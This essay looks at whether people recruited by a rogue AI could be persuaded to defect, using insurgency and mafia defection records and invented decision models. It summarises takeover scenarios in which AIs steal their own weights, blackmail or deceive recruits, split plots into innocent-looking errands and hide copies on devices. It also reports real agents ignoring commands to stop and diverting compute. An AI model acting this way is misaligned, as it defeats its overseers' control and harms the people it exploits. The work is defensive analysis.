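# Whether humans recruited by a rogue AI could be induced to defect

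## Who an AI's human recruits would be and what defecting would mean

An AI takeover scenario is a detailed account of how AI systems could overpower or displace human authority. In many of these scenarios, people help the AI by renting servers for it, signing a lease, moving a crate or vouching for it at a bank. The AI is a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped the control of its developers and operators and pursues aims they did not approve. A recruit is anyone who does something for it, knowingly or not.

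States have often weakened insurgencies and mafias by offering money, protection or a lighter sentence to members who left and talked. The same method might work on an AI's recruits. If it did, the defenders (the states, police forces, companies and allied AI systems trying to stop the rogue AI) would get information from inside an operation they could otherwise barely see. Few people have written about this exact question, so most of the evidence comes from human organisations that resemble such a network in some respects, and from scenarios about rogue AI, which reflect only what their authors find plausible.

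### Why an AI would need people

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, without any of them being far more capable than humans. Suppose that training such a system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky put this at roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

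A population of that kind is vulnerable because it depends on physical servers, most of them in a few areas that people could attack or switch off if they realised what was happening. Karnofsky's AIs therefore want an "AI headquarters", his term for property they control where they can run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and weapons undisturbed. They look for human allies to help them get one.

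He lists four ways of winning them over: manipulation, deception, threats (including blackmail) and sincere promises. The promise is that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Only the promise requires the recruit to know that the principal, the party for whom the work is ultimately done, is an AI, because a blackmailer can stay anonymous and a deceiver usually has to.

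The allies mainly serve as the official owners of the AI's headquarters, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect the danger or respond to it. The AI gives them valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money, and asks them to rent servers and buy property. Karnofsky also imagines threats against people in key positions, such as political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. Other helpers, some of them unaware of the plan, might manufacture robots with back doors that could let the AIs take control later. In a variant where humans keep advanced AI scarce, a single escaped system copies itself onto hacked servers, recruits a few allies and makes money until those allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative trading.

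Karnofsky offered all this as speculation, and in his scenario an AI does not strictly need human allies. He points out that people can rent server time without appearing in person, so an AI could pose as a customer, sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. Physical work is harder to fake, but hiring people to do it has become easier. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents, usually working for a company or developer, already hire people by skill, location and price.

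The need for people may also be temporary. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses the point at which AI systems could survive the death of every human by repairing their own machines, running the power plants, mining quartz and turning it into chips. Before that point, an AI that wants to last needs human labour, most of it from workers doing their usual jobs. As that point approaches, an AI would have a growing reason to drop its recruits, because they could expose it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which concerns human plotters, notes that AI could develop autonomous weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". A rogue AI could reason the same way. Defection would matter most while the AI still depends on human labour.

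### What recruits know in the scenarios

Nobody has publicly documented a rogue AI running a network of human recruits, so the stories are the only source for what recruits might know. In the incidents from early 2026 that Fortune (2026) collected, AI agents acted without human helpers. One published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, one deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and one diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

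The most varied cast of human recruits appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its central chapters follow Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company, Galvanic. Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), sets up a hidden copy of itself on 2,000 chips, and then starts acquiring money and recruiting people.

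Most of the people Sable recruits know very little. It picks an isolated man in North Dakota because he won't ask many questions, arranges for him to get very rich by gambling, and has him keep half a dozen robots in his barn. It looks for a jaded biomedical researcher who will do after-hours bench work for bribes. It nudges a group of people in their twenties to found a biology laboratory and to email an investor who wants exactly that. Crime bosses get useful software and bigger profits, and come to depend on both. The exceptions are members of scattered online groups who admire AI advice and volunteer to join Sable's "cult". They know they are taking instructions from an AI, and their tasks are mostly fun and harmless, and occasionally a little lucrative.

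Even the cultists don't know what the tasks are for. One of them plays the bagpipes all night on a dare from the group. A neighbour who works at a virology institute partly blames the lost sleep for his sore throat, which is actually the first sign of an engineered plague. If the bagpiper had told the police everything the next morning, they would have learned only about the dare. After his arrest, the neighbour tells interviewers that his chatbot persuaded him to make the virus, but in the chat logs the model repeatedly warns him that the idea is stupid and dangerous.

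Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending of their story is a prediction. In a note on the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events and wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Recruits who know almost nothing suit that purpose. The book shows how such ignorance could come about, but not how common it would be.

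Helpers are much better informed in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario by a different writer that branches off from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. About 100,000 rogue AIs are at large by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027, with no single mastermind. About 70 percent of the early ones only try to earn money, often for the people who launched them. Many countries make it a crime to pay rogue AIs or assist them in any way, and require cloud companies to verify their customers. The AIs get around the checks by hacking or by getting help through payment, persuasion, deception or coercion.

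In one episode of the scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency, and works out that the customer may be a highly capable AI. Telling the authorities would probably lead to confiscation without compensation. So the provider, or one of its employees (the scenario leaves this open), copies the AI's weights and sells access on the dark web. Whoever does this has good evidence and a fair idea of what it means, but keeps quiet because reporting would cost money, not out of loyalty to the AI or fear of it.

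A third story is closer to Sable's. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines an escaped system named U3, though he stresses that he is not making a prediction. According to the summary in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, U3 designs bioweapons in simulation and tricks human scientists into running the tests. These recruits are highly trained but do not know whom they are working for.

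### Five kinds of recruit

The people in these stories differ in what they know and in why they help, and both affect whether anyone could turn them.

The unwitting worker does not know who the principal is, or does not know that the task serves a harmful plan. U3's scientists and the young founders of the laboratory are examples. The person or AI that gives such a worker instructions is called a handler, and an AI handler may pose as a person. Two old espionage techniques would help keep the worker ignorant. Compartmentalisation divides the work so that each person knows only their own part. Under a false flag, the recruiter pretends to act for someone else, such as a film company or a friendly government.

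A paid accomplice suspects a crime but does not suspect that an AI is behind it. A researcher bribed to do secret lab work at night, for example, knows that an honest employer would not pay for this, and may think the money comes from a drug company or a foreign intelligence service. Unlike an unwitting worker, a paid accomplice has something to hide from the police.

The coerced person acts under threat. Sable considers blackmailing people over secrets it has stolen from their computers or inferred from its training data. Someone in this position may want to get out more than any other recruit does, but going to the authorities could expose the secret.

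Some recruits would know that they serve an AI and want to. An April Fools' Day essay, which its writer described as half serious, divides them into "rationalists", who share the AI's goals, and "believers" or friends, who care about the AI itself. In its example, an AI seeks a monopoly of nuclear weapons in order to make more paperclips. The rationalists support it because they think the monopoly would improve on the present, while the friends support it even though they prefer staples. The essay's serious claim is that an AI could find lonely people, become their closest companion and ask almost anything of them. The evidence is thin. The writer cites companion apps and an AI streamer with more than 300,000 followers, and admits to having held the draft back for two years for lack of numbers. Affection for a chatbot does not show that someone would help it commit a crime, though Sable asks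 its admirers only for harmless things such as bagpipes.

An insider is a recruit with a job at an AI company, a cloud provider, a laboratory or a government agency. Insiders can have any motive: Sable considers enticing corporate spies at Galvanic to carry its weights out, the cloud employee wants money, and Karnofsky's political leaders give in to threats. An insider usually knows more than a hired courier and has access that the AI would find hard to replace, so both sides have more reason to compete for one.

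People can also move between these groups. An unwitting worker who begins to wonder about the parcels but keeps taking the money becomes a paid accomplice. If an accomplice tries to stop, the handler may use saved records to coerce them into continuing.

### What a recruit can do

Someone who receives an offer can turn it down and tell the authorities. This is an approach report, meaning a report by a person who was offered a task and did not carry it out. It is fairly easy to make, because the person has done nothing wrong and owes the principal nothing, and it may reach the defenders before the harm is done. Its weakness is that the person saw only the offer, which may have looked like any other dubious job advertisement.

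Someone who has already started can stop without telling anyone. The principal then loses a worker, but the defenders get no information. This option is clearly attractive to a paid accomplice, who avoids committing another crime and doesn't have to talk to the police about the last one.

A recruit defects by leaving the AI's service and helping the defenders, whether by reporting, testifying or informing. The recruit need not have understood the plot. A courier who drops the job and shows the police a strange set of instructions has defected, even if the courier thinks the sender was a smuggler. Guilty recruits usually need a reason to take the risk. The defenders can offer them an amnesty, which is a promise to waive or reduce punishment in return for leaving or cooperating. In mafia cases, a member who takes such a bargain often becomes an accomplice witness, who testifies against the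 group in exchange for leniency and protection.

A recruit who has changed sides can also stay in place as an informant, taking the handler's instructions and passing them to defenders. Defenders then learn about tasks as they arrive, and may be able to trace the payments and accounts behind them. The informant is in danger for as long as this continues, and has to deceive a handler that may be reading every message.

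Hardly anyone has asked which of these courses an AI's recruits would take. A reader of Karnofsky's essay came close when objecting to his comparison of an AI takeover to a civil war. The reader argued that civil wars set human interests against each other, whereas a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone and so give people an incentive to unite against the AIs, but conceded that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is not flawless. A commenter on the *Rogue Replication Timeline* guessed that rogue AIs would spend much of their early effort building power bases among humans. The scenario's writer agreed that some might and said the idea would be interesting to explore further.

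## The case that recruits could be turned: the record with insurgents and the mafia

Governments have persuaded many thousands of insurgents and mafiosi to change sides, usually in similar circumstances. The member fears something, such as prison, death in combat or execution by their own side, and gets an offer they believe. In return, they can give testimony or inside information, including names, hiding places and plans.

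A rough sum shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a mafia member thinks that, if they stay silent, the chance of a conviction is *p* and the sentence will be *F* years. If they talk, they serve a shorter sentence of *A* years, but run a risk *q* of a reprisal that they dread as much as *R* years in prison. They also give up income, status and friends, a loss they rate as equal to *B* years. It then pays to talk when

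*A* + *qR* + *B* < *pF*.

A member who stays silent and has an even chance of a 20-year sentence faces 10 years on average. Suppose a deal brings a 3-year sentence, a 5 percent risk of a reprisal as bad as 60 years in prison, and a loss of friends and income as bad as 3 years. Talking is then as bad as 9 years, so the member talks. If the risk of reprisal doubles to 10 percent, talking is as bad as 12 years and the member keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but states can change most of the terms. Police can raise the chance of conviction (*p*), prosecutors can shorten the sentence under the deal (*A*), and witness protection can lower the risk of reprisal (*q*). One defection can also lead to others, because each person who testifies raises *p* for everyone they name.

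### How many people left in South Vietnam

The largest numbers come from South Vietnam, where the government was fighting the Viet Cong, a communist-led insurgency backed by North Vietnam. In 1963, at the urging of American and British advisers who knew of similar efforts in the Philippines and Malaya, the government started the Chieu Hoi or "Open Arms" programme, which invited insurgents to defect. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973), a RAND history, puts the total at more than 194,000 "ralliers". To qualify, a person had to leave voluntarily while still able to fight, surrender to the government and cooperate with it. The count excludes people who deserted and went home.

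News of the offer spread largely by leaflet. In March 1969 alone, aircraft dropped about 713 million leaflets, and many ralliers named the safe-conduct pass as a main reason for defecting. Officials at a reception centre questioned them to catch infiltrators and learn about their old units and weapons. The ralliers then attended political lectures, could take some job training, and left after 45 to 60 days with a six-month exemption from military service.

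The yearly total fell to 5,417 in 1964, amid the political chaos after President Diem's overthrow, and peaked at 47,023 in 1969. That year about 28,000 Viet Cong soldiers and guerrillas rallied, equal to a fifth of the force's estimated strength. The programme was also cheap, costing about $14 per rallier until 1965 and about $350 by 1969.

These people defected despite serious danger. The Viet Cong treated defection as a crime punishable by death. Near Can Tho in late 1968, they killed the entire family of a defector who had guided allied forces to Viet Cong installations. According to a 1970 report, anyone who killed a defector would receive an honour that had previously required killing at least ten soldiers.

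By late 1967, American military intelligence officers admitted that most of their valuable intelligence came from ralliers. In April 1968 a rallier named Tran Van Dac revealed the plans for an offensive in early May. Ogden Williams, who then ran the American side of the programme, wrote that the offensive failed totally as a result, and that this alone justified the programme's entire cost that year. Some ralliers went on to fight their former comrades. At the peak, more than 2,500 were serving with American units, helping to find hidden fighters, mines and weapons. Spot checks suggested that fewer than 2 percent of ralliers returned to the Viet Cong.

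The counts are less reliable than they look. American advisers believed that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 ralliers were genuine. The count for 1969, the record year, is suspect because from late 1968 the government paid a bounty throughout the country to anyone who persuaded an insurgent to rally. The bounty ranged from 3,000 piastres for a guerrilla to 250,000 for the commander of a military region. About three quarters of the ralliers in the first half of 1969 arrived under this scheme. Many of the supposed persuaders had done nothing, and staff at the reception centres offered to split the bounty with new arrivals. Officials later reclassified some of that year's ralliers as refugees or forced labourers, and the scheme ended in the summer. The 1971 total of 20,244 is inflated because it includes 2,741 prisoners of war to whom the government gave rallier status.

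Koch had worked on the programme, relied on data from the people who ran it, and did not attempt a full critical assessment. But even if half of the reported ralliers were false, nearly 100,000 people would still have changed sides.

Most of the defectors were of low rank. Few senior Viet Cong came over, and hardly any North Vietnamese regulars did (368 in 1969). Kellen, an analyst whom Koch cites, thought the surrenders were never numerous enough to do the enemy serious damage. But in April 1971 a Viet Cong headquarters reported that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had gone over to the government. South Vietnam nevertheless lost the war in 1975, so a state can win over many of its enemy's helpers and still be defeated.

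How well the Viet Cong record applies to an AI's recruits depends partly on why the defectors left. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) drew on interviews and on record cards for more than a thousand defectors. According to Koch, it found that people left because of hunger, illness, constant movement, air attacks, close supervision and homesickness, and because life in the movement kept them from marrying, while ideology played little part. Reluctant members also seem to have left sooner. In a sample of 166 defectors, those who had joined under coercion had served a median of 7.5 months, against 36 months for volunteers. The sample contains only people who left, so it can't show what share of each group defected.

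### Whether the offer made the difference

Some ralliers would have left without an invitation, and Koch had no comparison group to show how many. A study of radio messages in central Africa comes closer to an answer. Joseph Kony formed the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group, in northern Uganda in the late 1980s and filled its ranks by abducting children. Uganda offered its members a blanket amnesty in 2000, but many were still afraid to go home. Local radio stations began broadcasting instructions for surrendering safely and messages from relatives. Former fighters also spoke on air to show that they were alive and free.

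In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) used differences in reception caused by terrain to measure the effect of the messages. Hills block FM signals, so one of two otherwise similar places may receive a station clearly while the other receives nothing. In a 2018 draft, they described dividing the region into squares 14 kilometres on a side and following each square from 2008 to 2015 as stations joined the campaign. They tested whether violence fell and escapes rose in squares that received more minutes of messages, either because a station had started broadcasting them or because several stations overlapped. As a check, they placed imaginary stations at random on the map and found that being within range of one had no effect.

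The broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned during the period, or about 14 percent, and for roughly 1,151 fewer deaths, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary of the published paper. The 2018 draft estimated 520 returnees and more than 2,200 fewer deaths. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the estimation method, but both versions found that the messages worked. In the draft, small amounts of messaging had almost no effect, while more than an hour a day raised the number of returnees by about 6 percent.

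The researchers could not observe which fighters heard which message, but about two thirds of the former fighters they surveyed in northern Congo said they had heard the broadcasts themselves while with the LRA. Some of the returnees were captives, who probably needed a safe way to leave more than they needed persuading.

On the published figures, about six in seven returnees would have left anyway. The offer seems mainly to help people who already want to go, by telling them how to leave and what will happen to them afterwards. That is still encouraging for defenders, because the LRA killed people on any suspicion of disloyalty and operated in remote areas where radio was almost the only way to reach its members. Ledio Cakaj and Paul Ronan, two researchers who study the group, reported in Good Authority that 80 percent of the Ugandan men who left its fighting force in 2012 surrendered voluntarily,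 while soldiers killed or captured the rest. Cakaj and Ronan found that messages worked best when they addressed particular commanders and used the voices or photographs of relatives and recent defectors.

### Getting mafia members to testify

An insurgent can help the defenders just by leaving and answering questions, but a mafia defector usually has to accuse former associates in court, in a culture whose rule of *omertà* forbids talking to the authorities at all. In 1991 Italy passed a law to break that rule. *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009) describes how the law offers former mobsters amnesty, protection and even money if they cooperate.

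In the published version of their study, *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (2014), Acconcia and colleagues analysed the law with an agency model, in which someone depends on a subordinate they can't fully control. The model allowed for dishonest public officials. They then compared Italian data from before and after 1991 and concluded that the programme appears to have strengthened both prosecution and deterrence, and that its success depended on how efficient the courts were.

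An amnesty law can weaken a criminal group even before any member talks. A boss who knows that any subordinate could inform on him to prosecutors has to pay more for loyalty, trust fewer people, or do without some of the help he wanted.

A comparison over time cannot isolate the law's effect, because much else changed in Italy in those years. In 1992 the mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded with harsher prison conditions and sent troops to Sicily. The link with court efficiency gives the economists' explanation some support, since the threat of a long sentence is weaker where trials take years. But places with fast and slow courts may also differ in other ways.

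In the 2009 version, Acconcia and colleagues argued that the right level of generosity for such an amnesty depends on how well the state protects witnesses, how reliable their testimony is, how much help the group gets from outsiders, and how closely its members stick together. Under the best policy in their model, more witnesses go with a lower conviction rate. Counting the people who talk is therefore a poor way to judge the law, as counting ralliers was for Chieu Hoi once bounties were offered.

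Offers of leniency do little to persuade witnesses who expect to be murdered for testifying. *United States' Witness Protection Program* (Safir, 1989) recounts that informants in the United States regularly refused to testify before 1971 because they feared violent revenge. That year, the federal government began the Witness Security Program, which gives witnesses and their families new identities and pays for their housing and living costs while they become self-sufficient. The U.S. Marshals Service, which runs the programme, says about 19,250 people have been protected so far. Its earlier count of 18,400 included about 8,500 witnesses and 9,900 family members.

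The US Marshals Service says that nobody who followed the witness protection programme's rules has ever been harmed or killed. An older leaflet limited this claim to people under its active protection. Neither version covers witnesses who broke the rules. On an archived page, the agency also reported an overall conviction rate of 89 percent in cases with protected witnesses, but it gave no rate for similar cases without them. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring and which witnesses to sponsor, and American federal prosecutors win most of their cases anyway. Better evidence for the programme is that thousands of people with good reason to fear revenge agreed to testify, whereas earlier informants had often refused.

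### Why an AI's recruits might be easier to turn

No published work seems to argue that defenders could turn a rogue AI's recruits in the same way, so the case for turning them extrapolates from the record with insurgents and mafias. It rests mainly on the ties these recruits would lack, the pay that keeps many of them working, and what would happen to them if the AI won.

The Viet Cong divided its fighters into cells of three who lived, worked and fought together and supervised one another. According to Cakaj and Ronan, LRA fighters identify closely with their former comrades. In a mafia, informing can mean sending a brother or a childhood friend to prison. By contrast, someone who rents servers for an AI has probably never met another recruit, and may know the handler only as a name on a screen. They have sworn no oath and have no relatives in the organisation.

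Such a recruit has a very small *B* in the calculation at the start, apart from the pay. If *B* falls from 3 years to zero in the invented example, a recruit does better by talking once the chance of conviction passes 30 percent, instead of 45 percent. Defenders could then turn people with weaker evidence against them or a less generous deal. This fits the Vietnamese figures on length of service, because most paid or unwitting recruits would be more like the people the Viet Cong had forced to join than like its volunteers.

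Leaving would also be physically easier for an AI's recruits than it was for LRA fighters. A courier who works for an AI probably lives at home and can phone the police. An LRA fighter who wanted to surrender faced a long and dangerous journey, and then perhaps a home village unwilling to forgive them, because many had been forced to kill relatives or friends when they were abducted.

The argument from weak ties doesn't apply to everyone. Recruits who admire the AI or regard it as their closest friend would have to break that bond to defect. They might behave more like the senior Viet Cong, who rarely defected and who, by some accounts, had based their identity on the certainty of victory.

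Recruits who work only for money could be won over by a higher offer. South Vietnam paid defectors about $10 for a hand weapon and up to a million piastres for leading troops to a large weapons cache, and it collected some 25,000 weapons between 1967 and 1970. An AI's recruit could similarly be paid for handing over a phone, a payment account, a delivery address or the key to a warehouse.

Defenders would have advantages in this kind of bidding contest. They may need to win a recruit over only once, while the AI has to keep paying for the recruit's loyalty. They can also offer freedom from prosecution, which a rogue AI cannot grant while the courts function. A rich AI could raise its pay, but human labour would then be more expensive for it, and a very high fee for a simple errand might arouse suspicion. As with the Italian law, the mere possibility of defection could force the AI to use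 fewer people than it wanted.

In Vietnam, however, bounties for defection attracted people who invented defections, and a well-advertised reward for informing on a rogue AI could draw so many false reports that the real ones would be hard to find. The size of the reward is also not the only factor. In the LRA study, the broadcasts had more effect when the price of cotton rose and less when the price of groundnuts rose. The researchers could not determine why, but the pattern suggests that an offer's success depends partly on what else people could earn.

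An AI's recruits might also have a reason to defect that insurgents and mafiosi did not, because their own side's victory could leave them dead or unrewarded. A guerrilla whose side wins can hope for land, a government post or at least a government he prefers. Koch noted that ambitious young men of humble origin joined the Viet Cong because it offered them a way up, and she quoted the analyst Douglas Pike's view that the expectation of victory had once held the movement together. In the worst takeover scenarios, a victorious AI's recruits would die with everybody else. In milder ones, they would depend on an AI that no longer needed their labour and had little reason to keep any promise of a reward.

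If recruits understood this, the facts alone might persuade some of them to leave. The LRA broadcasts worked partly by telling fighters about their own future, and defenders could do the same. Such a message would work only on recruits who knew, or came to believe, that they were working for an AI. It also faces a collective action problem, because a courier may reason that the AI will win or lose whatever one courier does, and so ignore the shared danger and consider only the fee. The argument is stronger for an insider whose help the AI can't replace, because that person's choice might affect the outcome. It may also persuade people who would be ashamed to have taken part, even if their part was small.

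### Whether the known defectors were already beaten

A sceptic could answer that most known defectors were exhausted, on the losing side or already in custody, whereas an AI in the middle of a successful takeover would look like the winner and its recruits would be living at home. The record partly supports this objection. In the first quarter of 1967, 10,603 people defected under Chieu Hoi. Only 2,541 did so in the first quarter of 1968, when the Viet Cong launched its Tet Offensive against cities across South Vietnam, and the numbers peaked after the offensive had failed. Cakaj and Ronan found that defections from the LRA slowed considerably in late 2014, as military operations against the group became less effective.

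Yet many people left before their side was beaten. In the first three months of Chieu Hoi, in 1963, 4,656 insurgents defected, almost two years before American combat troops arrived. Many defectors still expected the Viet Cong to win but left because their own lives in it had become too hard. Few of those Carrier and Thomson studied named its defeats among their reasons for leaving.

People also left the LRA for reasons other than military pressure. Seven fighters from Kony's inner circle defected in May 2015, reportedly after trying to kill him, although there was no public record of the American and Ugandan operation killing or capturing any fighters since the previous June. Another commander escaped in February 2016 after Kony executed a veteran and threatened to execute the commander too. An AI that blackmailed its recruits, or discarded them when they were no longer useful, might give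 the others similar reasons to leave while it was still strong.

A recruit's own position can also be much worse than the principal's. The American programme protects cooperating defendants as well as innocent witnesses, and a defendant can face decades in prison while the organisation outside thrives. An arrested courier is likewise in trouble even if the AI is doing well elsewhere. Police can put a recruit in that position without defeating the AI, but they need evidence of a crime and a prosecutor who is ready to make a deal.

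Exhaustion would be harder to replace as a reason to defect. A person who runs errands for an AI will not go hungry in a forest, and a fast takeover might leave little time for doubts to grow. Even among the Viet Cong's coerced recruits, those who defected had typically served for more than seven months. Defenders would have to reach people earlier and rely more on arrests and rewards. But someone who has worked for an AI for only three weeks has also had less time to commit serious crimes. A prosecutor could offer a full pardon far more easily to a courier who has delivered two parcels and hurt nobody than to a guerrilla who has been killing people for ten years.

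## The case that most could not be turned: where the comparison fails

The insurgents and mafiosi who changed sides knew which organisation they had joined and could describe it from the inside. They expected prison or death if they stayed, and they had heard of an offer from a government able to honour it. A pessimist would say that most of an AI's recruits would lack at least one of these conditions, and that lacking one is enough to prevent defection. For example, a courier who has delivered two parcels may see no reason to ask for a pardon, even if a prosecutor could easily grant one. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but economists who model organised crime, American antitrust officials and lawyers who study AI agents have each supplied parts of it.

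### Four conditions that must all hold

Recruits cannot defect from a plot they don't know about. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that divides a terrorist attack into errands and hires a different person for each. One buys fertiliser, one buys a backpack, one rents storage space, one finds out where a big sporting event will take place, and one buys tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and nobody could see the plot from one errand alone. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent, and treat them as the puppet of whoever planned the crime. People would have even less to notice if an AI influenced them without hiring them, because they would have no task, employer or pay to report. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that gains someone's trust and then, when they are choosing between two actions, nudges them towards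 the one that suits its plan.

The recruit must also have useful evidence to offer. A mafia soldier can identify his boss, and his evidence may help to jail the man who would otherwise take revenge on him. An AI's pieceworker may have only an inactive chat account, a payment reference and the address of an empty warehouse. Defenders have little reason to be generous to such a witness. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of their study of Italy's law, shows that the best amnesty in its model is smaller when the informant's evidence does less to convict the boss.

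A recruit who has useful information must also be willing to risk sharing it. A mafia witness has some idea of what his former associates can do to him, and the police can arrest them. A recruit who has dealt only with a name on a screen can't tell how much the AI sees or whether it could hire someone to hurt him. Even after the AI's apparent defeat, someone who had informed on it could never be sure that it was gone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a rogue AI could hide pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices and restart when the authorities relaxed their emergency measures.

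The last condition is trust in the defenders. Viet Cong defectors could carry a printed safe-conduct pass, and Italian mafiosi could read a statute, but nobody appears to have drafted a similar offer for people who have worked for a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher's plan for regaining control lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power as things the authorities could cut off, but it leaves out human helpers, even though the plan describes persuading people as one of the riskier methods left to an AI once better security has closed the easier ones. In some countries, a recruit might have nobody safe to tell. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a scenario in which a rogue AI wins over a dictator with technological or political favours, and the local police would then be working for someone the AI had also recruited.

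Coming forward can also create the legal trouble that an amnesty is supposed to remove. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A courier who tells the police that the job always seemed odd gives them evidence of suspicion, while one who says nothing may pass for an innocent agent.

Conditions that each look fairly likely can be unlikely in combination. If each of the four held for half of all recruits, independently of the others, only one recruit in sixteen would meet them all. The conditions overlap, because someone who knows more usually has more to tell, so the real share could be higher. An AI with many recruits would still be exposed. If 50 recruits each had an independent one-in-sixteen chance of defecting, the chance that at least one did would be about 96 percent.

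A pessimist can accept that figure, because a recruit paid by the task may be able to reveal only one errand. The AI also chooses whom to hire and what to tell them. It could tell couriers as little as possible, pick frightened people for jobs that reveal more, and give the most sensitive work to other AI systems.

### A rule for the recruit's choice

Fear and distrust come in degrees, so it helps to put them into a calculation. The earlier sum for a mafia member assumed that the state would keep its word. The rule below drops that assumption and adds a reward for defecting and pay for staying. Its letters have new meanings. A recruit who knows enough to have a choice defects when

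*aR* − (1 − *a*)*J* − *rH* > *W* − *cJ*.

The left side is the value of defecting. The recruit thinks there is a chance *a* that the defenders will honour the amnesty and pay a reward *R*. If they don't, the recruit gets no reward and suffers the full punishment, a loss of *J*. There is also a chance *r* that the AI retaliates and does harm of size *H*.

The right side is the value of staying. The recruit collects pay *W* but faces a chance *c* that the police will catch them anyway and they will suffer the punishment *J*. Every amount is in money, so the cost of prison or injury is the most the recruit would pay to avoid it.

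A quiet exit is worth −*cJ*. The pay stops, but the police may still discover the work already done.

Acconcia and colleagues built their model on a similar comparison. Their criminal weighs a reduced sentence and possible revenge if he talks against the risk of a full sentence and the strain of a trial if he doesn't. But he makes this choice after the boss has paid him, when the police are already investigating him and the state has committed to the amnesty. The economists left earlier confessions out of the model because Italian mafiosi rarely talked before they were under investigation. An AI's pieceworker would often still be earning, under no investigation and unsure whether any amnesty would hold.

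### Three invented cases

The figures below are made up to illustrate the rule and are in thousands of dollars. The last two columns describe the same person facing two different offers.

| | Mafia insider | AI pieceworker, poor offer | AI pieceworker, better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the amnesty will hold (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Reward (*R*) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of punishment (*J*) | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
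| Chance of retaliation (*r*) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Harm from retaliation (*H*) | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Pay from staying (*W*) | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of capture anyway (*c*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Value of defecting** | −210 | −195 | −1 |
| **Value of staying** | −300 | −5 | −5 |
| **Value of a quiet exit** | −500 | −10 | −10 |

For the mafia insider, defecting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −210. Staying is worth 200 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −300. Both options are bad, but defecting is less bad, so he defects.

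For the pieceworker with the poor offer, defecting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 200 − 0.2 × 500 = −195, while staying is worth 5 − 0.05 × 200 = −5. The pieceworker therefore stays, even though they earn a fortieth of what the insider earns and have far less to fear from revenge.

The better offer is more credible, pays twice as much and comes with protection that cuts the chance of retaliation to 2 percent. Defecting is now worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 − 0.02 × 500 = −1. That is higher than −5, so the same person defects.

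The pieceworker's pay has little to do with the first refusal. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job offers from RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, and found a median price of $25 per worker. At that price, the pieceworker would need 200 jobs to earn the $5,000 in the example. If the pieceworker earned only $25 in total, staying would be worth about −10 instead of −5, which is still far better than the −195 for defecting. Defenders could easily outbid the AI's wages and still fail, because this worker stays quiet for fear of punishment and revenge after talking.

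### Why so little pushes the pieceworker to talk

The insider talks mainly because he expects to go to prison if he doesn't. If his chance of capture were 5 percent, like the pieceworker's, staying would be worth 150 and he would keep quiet. With his other figures unchanged, he talks only if he thinks his chance of capture is above 41 percent.

Antitrust officials know this problem from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In the United States, the first company to confess and cooperate escapes criminal prosecution, and so do its cooperating employees. Hammond (2004), in *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, a speech he gave as director of criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, named three requirements for leniency to work: severe penalties, a real fear of detection, and predictable treatment for companies. He warned that cartel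 members who don't fear detection will not report themselves, however good the offer. Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti (2024), in *Criminal network, leniency, and market externalities*, found a similar limit when they modeled a supplier of illegal goods and competing dealers. In their model, rewarding only the first informant reduces crime more than rewarding all of them, but may fail if the chance of conviction without informants is too low.

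Cartel members also have reason to confess because a partner might do so first. Hammond described five conspirators who call an emergency meeting that only four attend. The four can't tell whether the missing man has gone to the authorities or just missed his plane, so each has a reason to reach the prosecutor before the others do.

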